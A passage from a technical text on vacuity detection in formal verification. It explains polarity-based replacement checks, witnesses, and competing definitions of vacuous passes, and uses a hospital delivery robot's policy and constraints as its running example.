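A part's polarity determines how changing it affects the whole constraint. If a positive part becomes easier to satisfy, so does the constraint. For example, raising the limit in C1 from 0.5 to 1 m/s gives the looser C2. If a negative part becomes easier to satisfy, the constraint becomes harder to satisfy. For example, widening C1's trigger from "within 2 m" to "within 3 m" means the robot must slow down more often.

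The engineer replaces a positive part of the constraint with *false*, or a negative part with *true*, and runs the model checker on the result. No other replacement of that part gives a stricter constraint, because no statement is harder to satisfy than *false* or easier to satisfy than *true*.

An engineer can check whether part of a constraint affects the verdict in one run, by replacing that part with whatever makes the constraint strictest. If the strictest constraint holds, every other replacement gives a looser constraint that also holds, so the part does not affect the verdict. If it fails although the original constraint holds, the replacement has changed the verdict, so the part does affect it.

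The argument depends on three conditions. The original constraint must hold, so the check makes sense only after the policy passes. The part must occur only once or have the same polarity everywhere it occurs. And every operator above the part must predictably preserve or reverse strictness, as ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U all do. "A if and only if B" violates the third condition because it contains both "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", which gives A both polarities. The same is true of "either A or B, but not both".

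### Replacing the response in C6 and the trigger in C1

In C6, the response F≤5 ¬lift has positive polarity, so the engineer replaces it with *false*:

G ((lift ∧ call) → false), which simplifies to G ¬(lift ∧ call)

The model checker proves that the robot is never in the lift while a wheelchair user calls it, so the response in C6 does not affect the verdict. Even if the hospital had asked the robot to lock the lift doors when a wheelchair user calls, the verifier would still have returned "holds".

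In C1, the trigger has negative polarity, so the engineer replaces it with *true*. This leaves G (v ≤ 0.5), which requires the robot to keep to 0.5 m/s everywhere. The hospital's policy drives at 1.5 m/s through empty corridors, so it violates this stronger constraint, which shows that the trigger matters. A policy that drives through the whole building at 0.4 m/s would satisfy the stronger constraint, so it would pass C1 vacuously even though the trigger occurs all day. Patients would still be as safe as C1 requires, which is one reason a vacuous pass is not always a fault.

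A test for antecedent failure alone would miss the crawling robot. Purandare and Somenzi found the same pattern in a circuit that multiplies floating-point numbers (*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, 2002). One constraint requires the output to be valid whenever a multiplication starts with two valid inputs. Multiplications do start, so replacing only the response revealed no problem. When they replaced each basic fact in the formula one at a time, the formula still passed after 20 of 24 replacements.

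One of these showed that the output was always valid, whether or not the inputs were, so the trigger was unnecessary. The others led them to an input that the model of the circuit's surroundings never set, and to a possible overflow in the exponent calculation.

The replacement check can also miss a trivially satisfied constraint, such as the regulator's C7, G (v ≤ 3). C7 has only one basic part, and replacing that part with *false* gives a constraint that no trace satisfies, so the check doesn't flag C7. Only the redundancy query reveals that C7 follows from the motor limit.

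### Witnesses

Model checkers usually give no example when a constraint holds, a gap that Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003) point out in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*. A failed replacement check fills it:

1. The model checker has proved C1, so every trace of the policy satisfies C1.
2. The engineer replaces C1's response with *false*, which leaves G ¬near, "nobody is ever within 2 m". The model checker returns a trace that breaks this, because a visitor walks past.
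3. That trace is one of the policy's traces, so it satisfies C1. It also contains a step at which somebody is near, so the robot must be moving at 0.5 m/s or less at that step.

The trace is a *witness* for C1. In Kupferman and Vardi's example, the rule is that every request is eventually granted, and an interesting witness contains a request. Purandare and Somenzi instead use "witness" for the modified formula, which can confuse readers who compare the papers.

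Each part of a constraint can have its own witness, but one trace is often a witness for several parts. If the robot drives down an empty corridor at 1.5 m/s and then passes a visitor at 0.4 m/s, the trace shows that both the trigger and the response of C1 matter.

The hospital should show witnesses to the people who wrote the constraints. The wheelchair users probably don't read temporal logic, but they can follow a story in which the robot rides up to the second floor, someone calls the lift at step 12, and the robot is out at step 15. Suppose the robot then stays parked directly in front of the lift doors. C6 holds because the robot has left the lift, but nobody in a wheelchair can get in. The users would spot this at once, whereas an engineer who reads only the formula and the verdict may never think of it. The model checker has already produced the trace, so showing it takes almost no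 extra work.

A witness is a single example, and the solver may return one that hides a weakness in the constraint. The first witness for the nurses' C3 may show a robot that stops and stays still, even though the wording also permits stop-and-go driving. The engineer can ask for several witnesses or add a condition, such as a stop command that lasts ten steps.

The engineer has no witness to show for the policy that avoids the lift. She can report that C6 holds and that, in every trace, the robot was elsewhere when a wheelchair user called the lift. The users can then decide whether that is good enough.

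### When the wording itself is to blame

C6 contains three basic facts: *lift* and *call* in the trigger, and a second *lift* in the response. All three have negative polarity, since the second *lift* is negated, so the engineer replaces each with *true*. The table compares the hospital's policy with another that takes the lift, sometimes stays in it for 20 steps, and gets out within 3 steps of a call.

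| Replaced by *true* | What remains | Policy that avoids the lift | Policy that uses the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lift* in the trigger | G (call → F≤5 ¬lift) | holds | holds |
| *call* | G (lift → F≤5 ¬lift) | holds | fails, because of a long ride |
| *lift* in the response | G ¬(lift ∧ call) | holds | fails, because someone calls during a ride |

The first row holds for both policies and would hold for any policy that satisfies C6. If a wheelchair user calls while the robot is outside the lift, "the robot is outside the lift within 5 steps" is already true. The condition "in the lift" in C6's trigger is therefore unnecessary, and a thorough check will report a vacuous pass however well the robot behaves.

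Purandare and Somenzi encountered this problem in a textbook model of philosophers who share chopsticks. Their check reported unneeded parts in a formula, but removing them shortened the formula without changing its meaning. They call such reports noise and consider them acceptable for the sake of a careful examination.

An engineer can filter out this kind of noise by also asking a satisfiability solver whether the original constraint already entails the stricter version, a query that doesn't involve the policy. If it does, the result comes from the wording and no policy can change it. The original constraint entails the stricter version in the first row of the table but not in the other two, so the passes in those two rows depend on what this policy does in this hospital.

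### Facts that occur more than once

The two mentions of *lift* in C6 illustrate another difficulty. If the engineer replaces either one with *true*, C6 still holds for the policy that avoids the lift. If the engineer replaces both, C6 becomes G ¬call, "no wheelchair user ever calls the lift", which is false. So C6 depends on *lift*, though not on either mention alone. This is the right result, because C6 holds due to the robot never being in the lift.

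Both mentions have the same polarity, so one replacement is enough to check both. By contrast, a constraint on the robot's medicine hatch requires it to stay locked once it is locked.

G (locked → X locked)

In "once the hatch is locked, it stays locked", the first *locked* is negative and the second is positive. Replacing both with *true*, or both with *false*, gives a formula that holds in every system. An engineer who tried only these two replacements would conclude that the constraint doesn't depend on the hatch. But replacing both with *near* gives "once somebody is near, somebody stays near", which fails when the last visitor walks away. The argument from polarity fails here because neither *true* nor *false* is the strictest replacement.

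One solution is to replace each occurrence separately, as Purandare and Somenzi do. Replacing the second *locked* with *false* turns the constraint into "the hatch is never locked". A policy that never locks the hatch satisfies this too, so its pass counts as vacuous.

Armoni and colleagues instead replace every occurrence of *locked* with a new variable x that can be true or false at any step, independently of everything else. The constraint becomes G (x → X x), which fails because x can be true at one step and false at the next. By this definition, the hatch constraint depends on *locked* even for a policy that never locks the hatch. The two definitions give different answers for the same policy, and people disagree about which better matches what an engineer wants to know.

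In LTL, the check with x is an ordinary verification run with one additional variable. It can be much harder in *branching* temporal logic, which describes the tree of possible futures at each state instead of single traces. The best-known branching logic, CTL, can express "wherever the robot is, it is still possible for it to reach its charger", which LTL can't. If x has to be a fact about states, a system with n states allows 2^n ways to choose the states where x is true, and deciding whether the constraint holds for all of them is coNP-complete. Witnesses are also more complicated in branching logic, because a single trace may not be enough to show why a statement about several possible futures is true.

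### How many extra runs the check takes

The engineer only needs to replace the basic facts, which are the smallest parts of the formula. Replacing a larger part gives a constraint at least as strict as replacing any basic fact inside it, so if every basic replacement fails, the larger ones will fail too. Each constraint therefore needs one extra run for each basic fact it mentions, counting repetitions. C1, C3 and C4 mention two each and C6 mentions three, so there are nine extra runs on top of the original four.

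When expanded, F≤5 ¬lift contains six copies of *lift*, one for the current step and one for each of the next five. The count above includes them as one occurrence. An engineer who replaces only the last copy instead learns whether the robot would also meet a deadline of 4 steps.

Each extra run is a problem of the same kind as the original, with a formula that is no longer.

| Logic | One verification run | Run plus all replacement checks, done separately |
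|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete; time up to exponential in the formula's length | still PSPACE; one more such run per basic fact |
| CTL | time proportional to formula length times system size | time up to quadratic in formula length |

Beer and colleagues' method needs only one extra run per constraint because it replaces only one part of the constraint. For the hospital, this would mean four extra runs instead of nine. The method would catch C6 but not the robot that crawls everywhere.

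The check often takes less computation than these figures suggest. On a good policy, most of the stricter versions fail, and a single trace that breaks a constraint is enough to show that it fails. The engineer can find such traces without a solver by running the policy in a simulator and evaluating the nine stricter constraints on the resulting traces.

Suppose the simulator produces a trace in which the robot drives at 1.5 m/s down an empty corridor. One step later the fire alarm sounds and a stop command becomes active while the robot is still moving. The robot slows down during the next step and then stands still, and a visitor walks up to it. This one trace breaks six of the nine stricter constraints:

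- C1: the robot exceeds 0.5 m/s, and a person comes near.
- C3: the robot moves for three steps in a row, and a stop command occurs.
- C4: there is a step without a stop command, and an alarm sounds.

Only the three versions of C6 remain. The satisfiability solver shows that C6 entails the first, so the verifier has to prove only the other two. The hospital therefore needs two extra verification runs, both for the one constraint that actually passed trivially.

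The constraints that the hospital skipped as redundant also need a vacuity check, because C2 can pass vacuously even when C1, which implies it, passes non-vacuously. A robot that never exceeds 0.8 m/s slows down for people to meet C1's limit, but it would meet the insurer's limit of 1 m/s without slowing down. The simulated trace rules this out for the hospital's policy, because the robot reaches 1.5 m/s. The trace also settles both replacements for C8, because they produce the same two formulas as the replacements for C1.

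It is still unclear whether the policy satisfies the building manager's C5 only trivially. With its trigger replaced by *true*, C5 requires the robot to stand still at least once in every four consecutive steps, and the robot does so in the simulated trace. Any longer drive down a corridor would settle the question.

### Measured overhead

Purandare and Somenzi measured how long a thorough check for trivial satisfaction takes, using 588 CTL formulas on 88 system models, mostly of hardware. Of these formulas, 470 held. Replacing each basic fact in those 470 gave 2,880 stricter formulas, about six per formula. Checking the stricter formulas one by one was clearly slower than the method the paper proposes, which usually took about as long as checking the original formulas alone.

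The method relies on the way a CTL model checker evaluates a formula from its smallest parts upward. The checker computes the set of states in which each part is true, combining these sets until it reaches the whole formula. When an engineer replaces one basic fact, only the sets for parts containing that fact change, so the checker can reuse the others. Polarity determines whether each changed set is larger or smaller than the original, so either set can serve as a starting point for computing the other.

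Sometimes the stricter formula already holds in every initial state, so there is no need to finish the computation for the original. In a few cases, this made the combined check faster than ordinary verification.

Of the 2,880 stricter formulas, 547 (19%) held. They were stricter versions of 100 formulas, about a fifth of those that had passed. The older method of Beer and colleagues applied to 411 of the 588 formulas and flagged 34. Some of the difference comes from formulas that the older method couldn't handle, and the paper doesn't separate these from the ones that the method checked but failed to flag.

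Most tools that verify neural networks don't compute sets of states in this way, so the low overhead may not carry over to them. Many of them use a solver to search for a violation. If the solver finds none, it can often produce a proof that none exists, and that proof contains information about vacuity.

### Reading vacuity off the solver's proof

Simmonds, Davies and colleagues (2010) use such proofs in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*. In bounded model checking (BMC), a solver looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, k. It receives one group of formulas describing what the system can do in k steps and another stating that the constraint fails within them. If the two groups contradict each other, the constraint holds up to step k, and the proof shows how the contradiction arises. Every fact has a separate variable for each step, so the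 solver treats *call* at step 3 and *call* at step 4 as unrelated.

For C6, the system's formulas imply that the robot is outside the lift at every step. The negated constraint requires a step at which the robot is in the lift and a wheelchair user is calling. The two statements about the lift already contradict each other. If *call* doesn't appear in the unsatisfiable core at any step, the same proof works with an arbitrary x in place of *call*, so the engineer knows without another run that C6 passes vacuously in *call*.

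A variable can also be dispensable even if it appears in the core. Suppose that *alarm* at time step 0 occurs only in the system's formulas and *alarm* at time step 1 only in the negated constraint. The proof never uses *alarm* to connect the two groups, so the contradiction remains if the engineer renames it in the constraint. Simmonds and colleagues call such a variable *locally irrelevant*. A more precise test traces the proof and also finds variables that occur in both groups at the same time step but that the proof eliminates within each group separately.

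A single proof can show that a pass is vacuous, but it can't rule vacuity out. For example, a constraint may require that either the robot never enters the lift or it never enters the kitchen, and the policy may avoid both. The solver may prove the constraint from the lift half alone. That proof shows that the kitchen half doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that the lift half doesn't matter either, even though the kitchen half would be enough to make the constraint true. VaqTree, a tool Simmonds and colleagues built, therefore uses the proof to find variables that don't matter, then checks each remaining variable with a separate run.

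On 121 test cases based on example models, VaqTree with the test for local irrelevance was faster than one run per variable in 70 cases. It was twice as fast in 30 of these and about ten times as fast in 20. In most of the other 51 cases, it was at most 3% slower. The more precise test rarely found anything extra, and in ten cases it took much longer than separate runs.

VaqTree may save much less time in a tool that translates the model into formulas once and reuses the result. In one of the industrial examples, from IBM, the constraint has eight variables. The original check took 11 seconds, eight separate vacuity runs took 118 seconds, and VaqTree took 89. But 116 of the 118 seconds went into translating the model again for each variable, and the solver needed only 2.4 seconds.

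The reported times also count producing the proof as part of the original check. For one constraint on a model of the PCI bus, separate runs took 13 seconds and VaqTree took 0.26, but producing the proof took another 5.6 seconds. Including that time reduces VaqTree's speedup from fifty times to about two.

A vacuous pass also applies only up to the bound k. If the lift is 60 steps from the robot's starting point, every constraint about the lift passes vacuously at k = 20, even for a policy that uses the lift all day. A witness remains valid at higher bounds, so a trace that exercises C6 within 20 steps is still a witness when the engineer raises the bound to 100.

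## Which vacuous passes point to a real fault

A policy that never drives faster than 0.4 m/s and never enters the lift satisfies C1 (slow down near people) and C6 (leave the lift when a wheelchair user calls it), but a thorough replacement check reports both passes as vacuous. Patients have no reason to object to the C1 pass, since the robot is slow near them and everywhere else. The C6 pass, however, gives wheelchair users no evidence of what the robot would do in a lift.

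If most reports were like the one about C1, engineers would soon stop reading them. Researchers have proposed several rival definitions of a vacuous pass, some to make the verdict more stable and others to leave out harmless cases.

### One mention at a time, or all together

Beer and colleagues call a pass vacuous if some part of the constraint does not affect the verdict. There are two ways to apply this definition when a part occurs more than once.

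- **Single occurrence:** the constraint still holds after the engineer replaces one mention of the part with *false* (positive polarity) or *true* (negative polarity).
- **Subformula:** the constraint still holds after she replaces all mentions of the part at once, whichever formula she puts in their place.

Each definition catches cases that the other misses. The constraint G (alarm → alarm), "whenever the alarm sounds, the alarm sounds", stays true whatever formula replaces both mentions of *alarm*, so it passes vacuously under the subformula definition. Replacing only the first mention with *true* gives "the alarm always sounds", and replacing only the second with *false* gives "the alarm never sounds". Both fail in a hospital with occasional alarms, so the pass is not vacuous under the single-occurrence definition.

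The opposite happens with a constraint on the medicine hatch:

locked ∧ G (lift → locked)

The constraint requires the hatch to be locked at the start and whenever the robot is in the lift. Replacing the second *locked* with *false* changes it to "the hatch is locked at the start and the robot is never in the lift". The timid policy satisfies this, so the pass is vacuous by single occurrence. Replacing both mentions with *false* makes the first half of the constraint false. Replacing *lift* with *true* requires the hatch to stay locked forever, which fails at the first delivery. The pass is therefore not vacuous under the subformula definition, although the robot never enters the lift.

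Armoni and colleagues give the general form of both examples and recommend running both checks. In one Intel design, a wrong assumption about the surroundings had fixed a signal at *false*, and only the single-occurrence check exposed the vacuous pass. They also recommend replacing the largest possible part, because that makes the simplified constraint easier to read. For C6, the simplified constraint is "the robot is never in the lift while a wheelchair user calls it".

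### When irrelevant facts change the verdict

A weakness of the subformula definition is that its verdict depends on which formulas are available as replacements, including ones unrelated to the constraint. The earlier constraint that a locked hatch stays locked, G (locked → X locked), passes when the hatch is always locked. If the world model includes visitors, replacing *locked* with *near* breaks the constraint, so the pass is not vacuous. If the world model contains only the hatch, nothing ever changes, so every formula is either always true or always false. No replacement then breaks the constraint, and the pass is vacuous.

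The same pass can also be vacuous in one logic and not in another. Suppose the robot is at its charger at step 0 and parked in a bay from step 1 on. The constraint X parked → X X parked requires that if it is parked at step 1, it is also parked at step 2. Since nothing changes after step 1, every LTL formula has the same truth value at steps 1 and 2. The constraint therefore holds whichever LTL formula replaces *parked*, so the pass is vacuous. If the logic also has an operator for "at the previous step", it can express "the robot was at its charger at the previous step", which is true at step 1 and false at step 2. Replacing *parked* with this formula breaks the constraint, so the pass is no longer vacuous.

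Armoni and colleagues' free variable x, which takes the place of every mention of the part, avoids both problems. They compare two versions.

- **Structure vacuity:** the constraint still holds for every choice of the *states* in which x is true.
- **Trace vacuity:** the constraint still holds on every trace for every choice of the *steps* at which x is true.

Structure vacuity and trace vacuity differ when a system returns to the same state. The model that contains only the locked hatch has a single state, so under structure vacuity x keeps one value forever. G (x → X x) therefore holds, and the pass is vacuous. Under trace vacuity, x can be true at step 0 and false at step 1, so the formula fails and the pass is not vacuous, whether or not the model includes visitors.

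Armoni and colleagues prefer trace vacuity. They prove that its result can change only if the traces change in the facts that appear in the constraint. It also takes less computation to check than structure vacuity, which is coNP-complete in the size of the system, and the system is usually far larger than the constraint.

### Constraints about possible futures

Trace vacuity works for LTL, but it runs into trouble in branching logics such as CTL. Consider this CTL constraint:

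AG (AX locked ∨ AX ¬locked)

AG means "always, in every possible future", and AX means "in every possible next state". The constraint requires that it is always settled one step ahead whether the hatch will be locked. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) argue in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that no pass of such a constraint should count as vacuous in *locked*. The hatch is either locked or unlocked in each next state, and the constraint is about whether those states agree.

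If each state of the model has exactly one next state, x has only one value there, so the constraint holds however the engineer assigns x to the steps. The pass is therefore vacuous under the natural extension of trace vacuity to trees of futures. Splitting every state into two identical copies gives a model that satisfies the same CTL formulas, but x can now be true in one copy and false in the other. The constraint with x then fails, so the pass is no longer vacuous.

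Two models are *bisimilar* if each can match every step of the other, indefinitely, and matching states agree on all basic facts. Gurfinkel and Chechik build this into their definition:

- **Bisimulation vacuity:** the constraint with x in place of the part holds in every model that is bisimilar to the original one, for every choice of the states in which x is true.

The definition covers models with duplicated states, so duplicating states can't change the verdict. The constraint on the hatch is non-vacuous in both models above.

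This stability can take a lot of computation to check. Deciding bisimulation vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL\*, a logic that contains both CTL and LTL. The problem is hard even for a model with a single state. If the constraint mentions only one fact, and x replaces it, every possible tree of futures counts as a bisimilar model, so the vacuity check has to decide whether the constraint is true in every conceivable system.

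Many constraints avoid this difficulty. For LTL, bisimulation vacuity gives the same verdicts as trace vacuity. If all mentions of a part have the same polarity, the subformula, structure, trace and bisimulation definitions all agree, and a single check with the part replaced by *true* or *false* is enough to test for vacuity. Every basic fact in C1 to C8 meets this condition, so the hospital can ignore the differences between these definitions until somebody writes a constraint like the ones on the hatch.

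The table shows which changes can alter each definition's verdict.

| Definition | Add an unrelated fact to the model | Split states into identical copies | Add an operator to the logic | Reword the constraint equivalently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single occurrence | no | no | no | yes |
| Subformula, any formula as replacement | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Structure vacuity | yes | yes | no | yes |
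| Trace vacuity, in LTL | no | no | no | yes |
| Trace vacuity, extended to branching logic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Bisimulation vacuity | no | no | no | yes |

No definition passes the last test. The regulator's C7, G (v ≤ 3), has no superfluous part, but the equivalent wording "whenever the alarm sounds or does not sound, speed is at most 3 m/s" passes vacuously in *alarm* under every definition. This is hard to avoid, because vacuity concerns the parts of a written formula, and equivalent formulas can have different parts. Gurfinkel and Chechik call their definition robust because changes to the model or the logic do not affect it, but they do not claim that it is unaffected by rewording.

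Single occurrence is more sensitive to wording than the others. Under it, C6 is vacuous even for a policy that uses the lift properly, because the first mention of *lift* is superfluous. The shorter equivalent, G (call → F≤5 ¬lift), is not vacuous for the same policy. Under trace vacuity, neither wording is vacuous, because x replaces both mentions of *lift* at once.

### Patterns that take several steps

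Engineers often describe triggers as patterns of events, using regular expressions. In these, a dot means "followed by" and a star means "any number of times, including none". Suppose the hospital wants the hatch to open once a pharmacist has approved a nurse's request:

G ((request · (¬approve)\* · approve) triggers open)

The constraint requires the hatch to be open at the step after the first approval that follows a request. A robot can satisfy it while ignoring the pharmacist completely, by opening the hatch right after the request and leaving it open.

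A basic fact picks out single steps, whereas a pattern picks out intervals with a start and an end. Flaisher, Grumberg and Vardi, who had worked on trace vacuity with Armoni and colleagues, joined Bustan and Kupferman to define a matching kind of vacuity:

- **Regular vacuity:** the constraint still holds when an interval variable y replaces a pattern, for every choice of the intervals that y stands for.

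In the example, the engineer replaces only the part about approval, (¬approve)\* · approve. The hatch is open at every step after a request, so the constraint holds for all intervals, and the check shows that approval does not affect the result. Replacing the whole pattern would not reveal this, because the hatch is closed before any request. In the original hardware example, a circuit grants requests without waiting for an acknowledgement.

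Two weaker versions of the definition count more passes as vacuous. One, *modulo duration*, allows only intervals as long as the pattern. Suppose a start-up constraint requires the robot to be ready at step 3 if the first three steps are "switched on", "testing" and "test passed". The robot is never ready before step 3 and always ready from then on, even after a failed test. Under the full definition, y can stand for the interval from step 0 to step 1, which would require the robot to be ready at step 1. It isn't, so the pass is not vacuous. Under the weaker version, y always ends at step 3, when the robot is always ready, so the pass is vacuous. Here the weaker version finds the more important problem, that the robot is ready for work even after failing its test.

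*Modulo expression structure* replaces the basic facts inside the pattern, one at a time. Suppose a constraint requires the robot to stand still at step 2 if there is a stop command at step 0 and an alarm at step 1. The robot stands still for two steps after either event, so either one alone is enough to make it stand still at step 2, and the pass is vacuous under this version. It is not vacuous modulo duration, because the robot keeps moving if neither event occurs.

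The known algorithm for checking the full definition needs exponential space, and the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, whereas ordinary verification in this language and both weaker versions are PSPACE-complete. The full check also reduces to ordinary verification if each pattern occurs only as a trigger, or only as something that must happen. Flaisher found few industrial specifications that use the same pattern in both ways.

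### What engineers found in practice

Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory wrote in 1997 that when engineers first verify a new hardware design, about one specification in five typically passes vacuously. They added that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem", which may lie in the design, its specification or its environment. Papers by Gurfinkel and Chechik and by Armoni and colleagues quote this to explain why vacuity matters.

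The statement summarises one group's experience and doesn't give the number of designs covered. It also rests on Beer and colleagues' narrow check, which replaces only the response and so would report the timid robot's pass on C6 but not its pass on C1. "Always" therefore refers mainly to triggers that never occur, and the statement provides little evidence about harmless passes of the other kind.

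Beer and colleagues also looked at witnesses for the specifications that passed non-vacuously, and found a problem in about 10% of them. If 100 specifications pass, 20 of them vacuously, that means 20 faults among the vacuous passes and about 8 among the other 80. An engineer who investigated only the vacuous passes would miss more than a quarter of the faults.

Armoni and colleagues describe similar experience at Intel, where they considered a verification task complete only after a vacuity check. The check was most useful when engineers had simplified a model to make verification feasible and accidentally removed something important. It also found two faults in a power-management controller whose specifications had the form "in state i, if a condition holds, the next state is j".

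In one case, a bug in the design prevented the condition from ever occurring. In the other, an engineer had written an assumption that the next state was "j or k", but the tool combined the binary codes of the two states bit by bit. The code for j was 111, and combining 111 with any other code gives 111. The assumption therefore ruled out any transition to k, so a specification about that transition passed vacuously.

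Only one of Purandare and Somenzi's three case studies, the floating-point multiplier, revealed faults. In the model of philosophers, the vacuous passes reflected only how the properties were worded.

The remaining case is a circuit that averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream. A reset sets the stored minimum to the largest possible number and the stored maximum to zero. The constraint describes what may follow a reset, and its trigger compares every bit of both numbers with these values. The check showed that comparing the first bit of each number is enough. After any input, the minimum is no larger than the maximum, so only a reset can leave the minimum starting with 1 and the maximum with 0. The circuit had no error, but Purandare and Somenzi could replace the constraint with a stricter one.

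They conclude that most vacuous passes in their experiments led to improved verification. That includes stricter constraints as well as bugs, so the claim is weaker than IBM's. Three hand-picked examples can't show what share of vacuous passes are faults. None of this evidence concerns neural networks or constraints written by patients and insurers, so the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to the hospital.

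### Reporting only triggers that never occur

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) note in *Vacuity in practice* that checking for vacuity under some definitions takes a great deal of computation, and that, according to earlier studies, engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. A user may therefore wait a long time for results that don't interest her.

Their remedy is a narrower definition, *temporal antecedent failure*. It extends the old idea of a trigger that never occurs to conditions spread over several steps. Suppose a constraint for the lift reads:

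G (call → X (lift → X ¬lift))

One constraint requires that if the robot is in the lift one step after a wheelchair user calls, it be out at the following step. Calls occur all day, so checking only whether they occur reveals no problem. But the timid robot is never in the lift after a call, so the constraint never requires it to leave. Beer and colleagues had already used a formula of this form to show that a constraint can pass vacuously in more than one place.

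A check for temporal antecedent failure does not flag a response that always holds, such as the timid robot's low speed, or superfluous words in a trigger that does occur. But Ben-David and colleagues report that in their experience temporal antecedent failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Ben-David also co-wrote the IBM paper, so the two "always" claims are not independent.

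The check needs no separate run for each part of the constraint. Ben-David and colleagues use the automaton that the model checker builds for the original constraint, and report a negligible increase in running time. For the lift constraint, the automaton would have stages such as "a call has occurred" and "the robot was in the lift at the next step". If the search never reaches the second stage, the condition never occurs. The tool also explains why the pass is vacuous.

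The narrower definition can miss serious faults. The robot that opens the hatch before the pharmacist approves has no temporal antecedent failure, because requests and approvals both occur. A check for regular vacuity detects this fault.

### Ranking reports by coincidence

Ben-David and Kupferman (2013), in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, keep all the reports and rank them by how likely the stricter constraint, the one left after the replacement, is to hold on a random trace. In such a trace, a coin toss decides whether each basic fact is true at each step. The less likely the stricter constraint is to hold, the more alarming it is that the system satisfies it.

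This ranking works well for "every request is eventually followed by a ready signal". Replacing the response turns the property into "there is never a request", which has probability 0 on an infinite random trace because a request will eventually occur. Replacing the trigger turns it into "the ready signal keeps coming back", which has probability 1. The ranking therefore puts the missing requests first, as most engineers would.

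It doesn't distinguish between the timid robot's two passes. C1 without its trigger becomes "speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s", and C6 without its response becomes "the robot is never in the lift during a call". Both have probability 0, because on an infinite random trace anything that can happen at a single step eventually happens.

Counting only a limited number of steps makes the problem worse. If coin tosses decided speeds and lift calls, the speed condition would hold over 20 steps with probability (1/2)^20, about one in a million. The lift condition would hold with probability (3/4)^20, about one in 300, because breaking it takes two particular coin results in the same step. By this measure, the harmless pass on C1 is the more suspicious of the two. But real speeds and lift calls are not coin tosses, and a robot can drive slowly on purpose.

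### What the hospital learns about the timid robot

The table lists what each check would report for a policy that never exceeds 0.4 m/s and never enters the lift.

| Check | C1 (slow near people) | C6 (leave the lift) |
|---|---|---|
| Beer and colleagues, response only | nothing | vacuous: never in the lift during a call |
| Single occurrence | vacuous: the trigger *near* is superfluous | vacuous in *call* and in each mention of *lift* |
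| Subformula, structure, trace, bisimulation | vacuous: *near* is superfluous | vacuous in *call* and in the response, but not in *lift* |
| Regular vacuity | does not apply, no patterns | does not apply, no patterns |
| Temporal antecedent failure | nothing | vacuous: the trigger never occurs |
| Ranking by random traces | probability 0, top rank | probability 0, top rank |

If the hospital had time for only one check, temporal antecedent failure would suit these two constraints best, because it reports only the pass that needs attention.

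A superfluous trigger can be harmful, because the response happens whether or not the trigger occurs. Patients don't mind if a robot moves slowly when nobody is near, although nurses may complain about late medicines. But a pharmacist would object to a hatch that opens without approval. Whether the pass is harmless depends on whether the constraint's author would accept the response at all times, which a solver cannot determine. The engineer can show the author the simplified constraint and ask, "The robot never exceeds 0.5 m/s anywhere. Is that all right?"

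The policy passes C6 vacuously because the robot is never in the lift when a wheelchair user calls. That probably suits wheelchair users if all the robot's deliveries are on the ground floor. If it is supposed to supply the upper floors, patients there are not getting their medicines, and a retrained policy that does take the lift might block it. The checks in the table can't distinguish these two cases, because the policy's traces look the same in both.

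## Why a constraint's trigger never occurs

C6 passes for the hospital's policy because the robot is never in the lift when a wheelchair user calls. The policy, the constraints themselves or the world model can each keep a trigger from occurring. An engineer can find the cause by asking three questions in order.

| Question | What she needs to answer it | Where to look if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
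| Does the trigger occur in any trace that satisfies all the constraints? | the constraints | the people who wrote the constraints or translated them into formulas |
| Does it occur in any trace that the world model allows, whatever the policy does? | the world model | the people who built the world model, unless the situation really is impossible |
| Does it occur in any trace of this policy? | the policy and the world model | the policy and the way the hospital trained it |

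Only the first two questions make sense before a policy exists. The order of the questions matters because the constraints may force a policy to avoid a trigger. Suppose the lift technician requires the robot to stay in the lift for at least ten steps after entering, and the head porter limits every ride to five steps. No trace that contains a ride satisfies both constraints, so every compliant robot stays out of the lift. An engineer who began with the third question would blame the training and retrain the policy without fixing the problem.

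### Vacuity without a system

In 2008, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, extended the idea of a vacuous pass to specifications that no system implements yet. They considered two definitions:

- A specification is inherently vacuous *by mutation* if an engineer can replace one of its parts with a free variable x, as in trace vacuity, and get an equivalent specification.
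- It is inherently vacuous *by model* if every system that satisfies it satisfies it vacuously.

The two definitions are equivalent, even though the second allows a different part to be idle in each system. If no part is idle in every compliant system, then each part matters in at least one of them. These systems can be combined into one that picks one of them at the start and behaves like it from then on. The combined system satisfies the specification, and every part matters in it, so the specification is not vacuous by model. Therefore, whenever all compliant systems pass vacuously, at least one part is idle in all of them, and an engineer can find it by testing the parts one at a time.

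Each test is a satisfiability query in which the solver looks for a trace that satisfies the specification but violates the version with x. For a trigger that might never occur, this amounts to looking for a trace that satisfies every constraint on the list and contains the trigger. In LTL, the query is in the same complexity class as the consistency check.

Constraints can be inherently vacuous even when their triggers occur. Suppose one author requires that in day mode the robot always eventually reports its position again, another requires the same in night mode, and a third requires that the robot always be in one of the two modes. Both triggers occur every day, but together the constraints only require the robot to keep reporting its position, whatever the mode. Fisman and colleagues use an example of this form to show how several authors can create vacuity without noticing. They would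 not always simplify such constraints, because the hospital may later want different rules for day and night, or add a third mode.

### A constraint that forbids fire alarms

Suppose that the evacuation officer adds a constraint to the original eight, so that the robot never comes to rest in a fire door:

C12: Whenever the fire alarm sounds, the robot keeps moving for that step and the next three.

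The longer list is still consistent, since a trace without an alarm can satisfy all nine constraints. But no compliant trace contains an alarm. If the alarm sounds at step t, C4 activates a stop command, and C3 then requires the robot to stand still at step t, t+1 or t+2, but C12 requires it to be moving at all three.

The robot can't prevent alarms, so the hospital now has a list of constraints that no policy is guaranteed to satisfy. Fisman and colleagues distinguish *satisfiable* specifications, which some trace satisfies, from *realizable* ones, which some system can guarantee whatever its inputs are. A specification that restricts the inputs may be satisfiable, but it is never realizable. The hospital therefore has to treat C4 as a fact about the wiring, because the robot controls neither the alarm nor the stop command. While the wiring is intact, the first alarm forces every policy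 to break C3 or C12.

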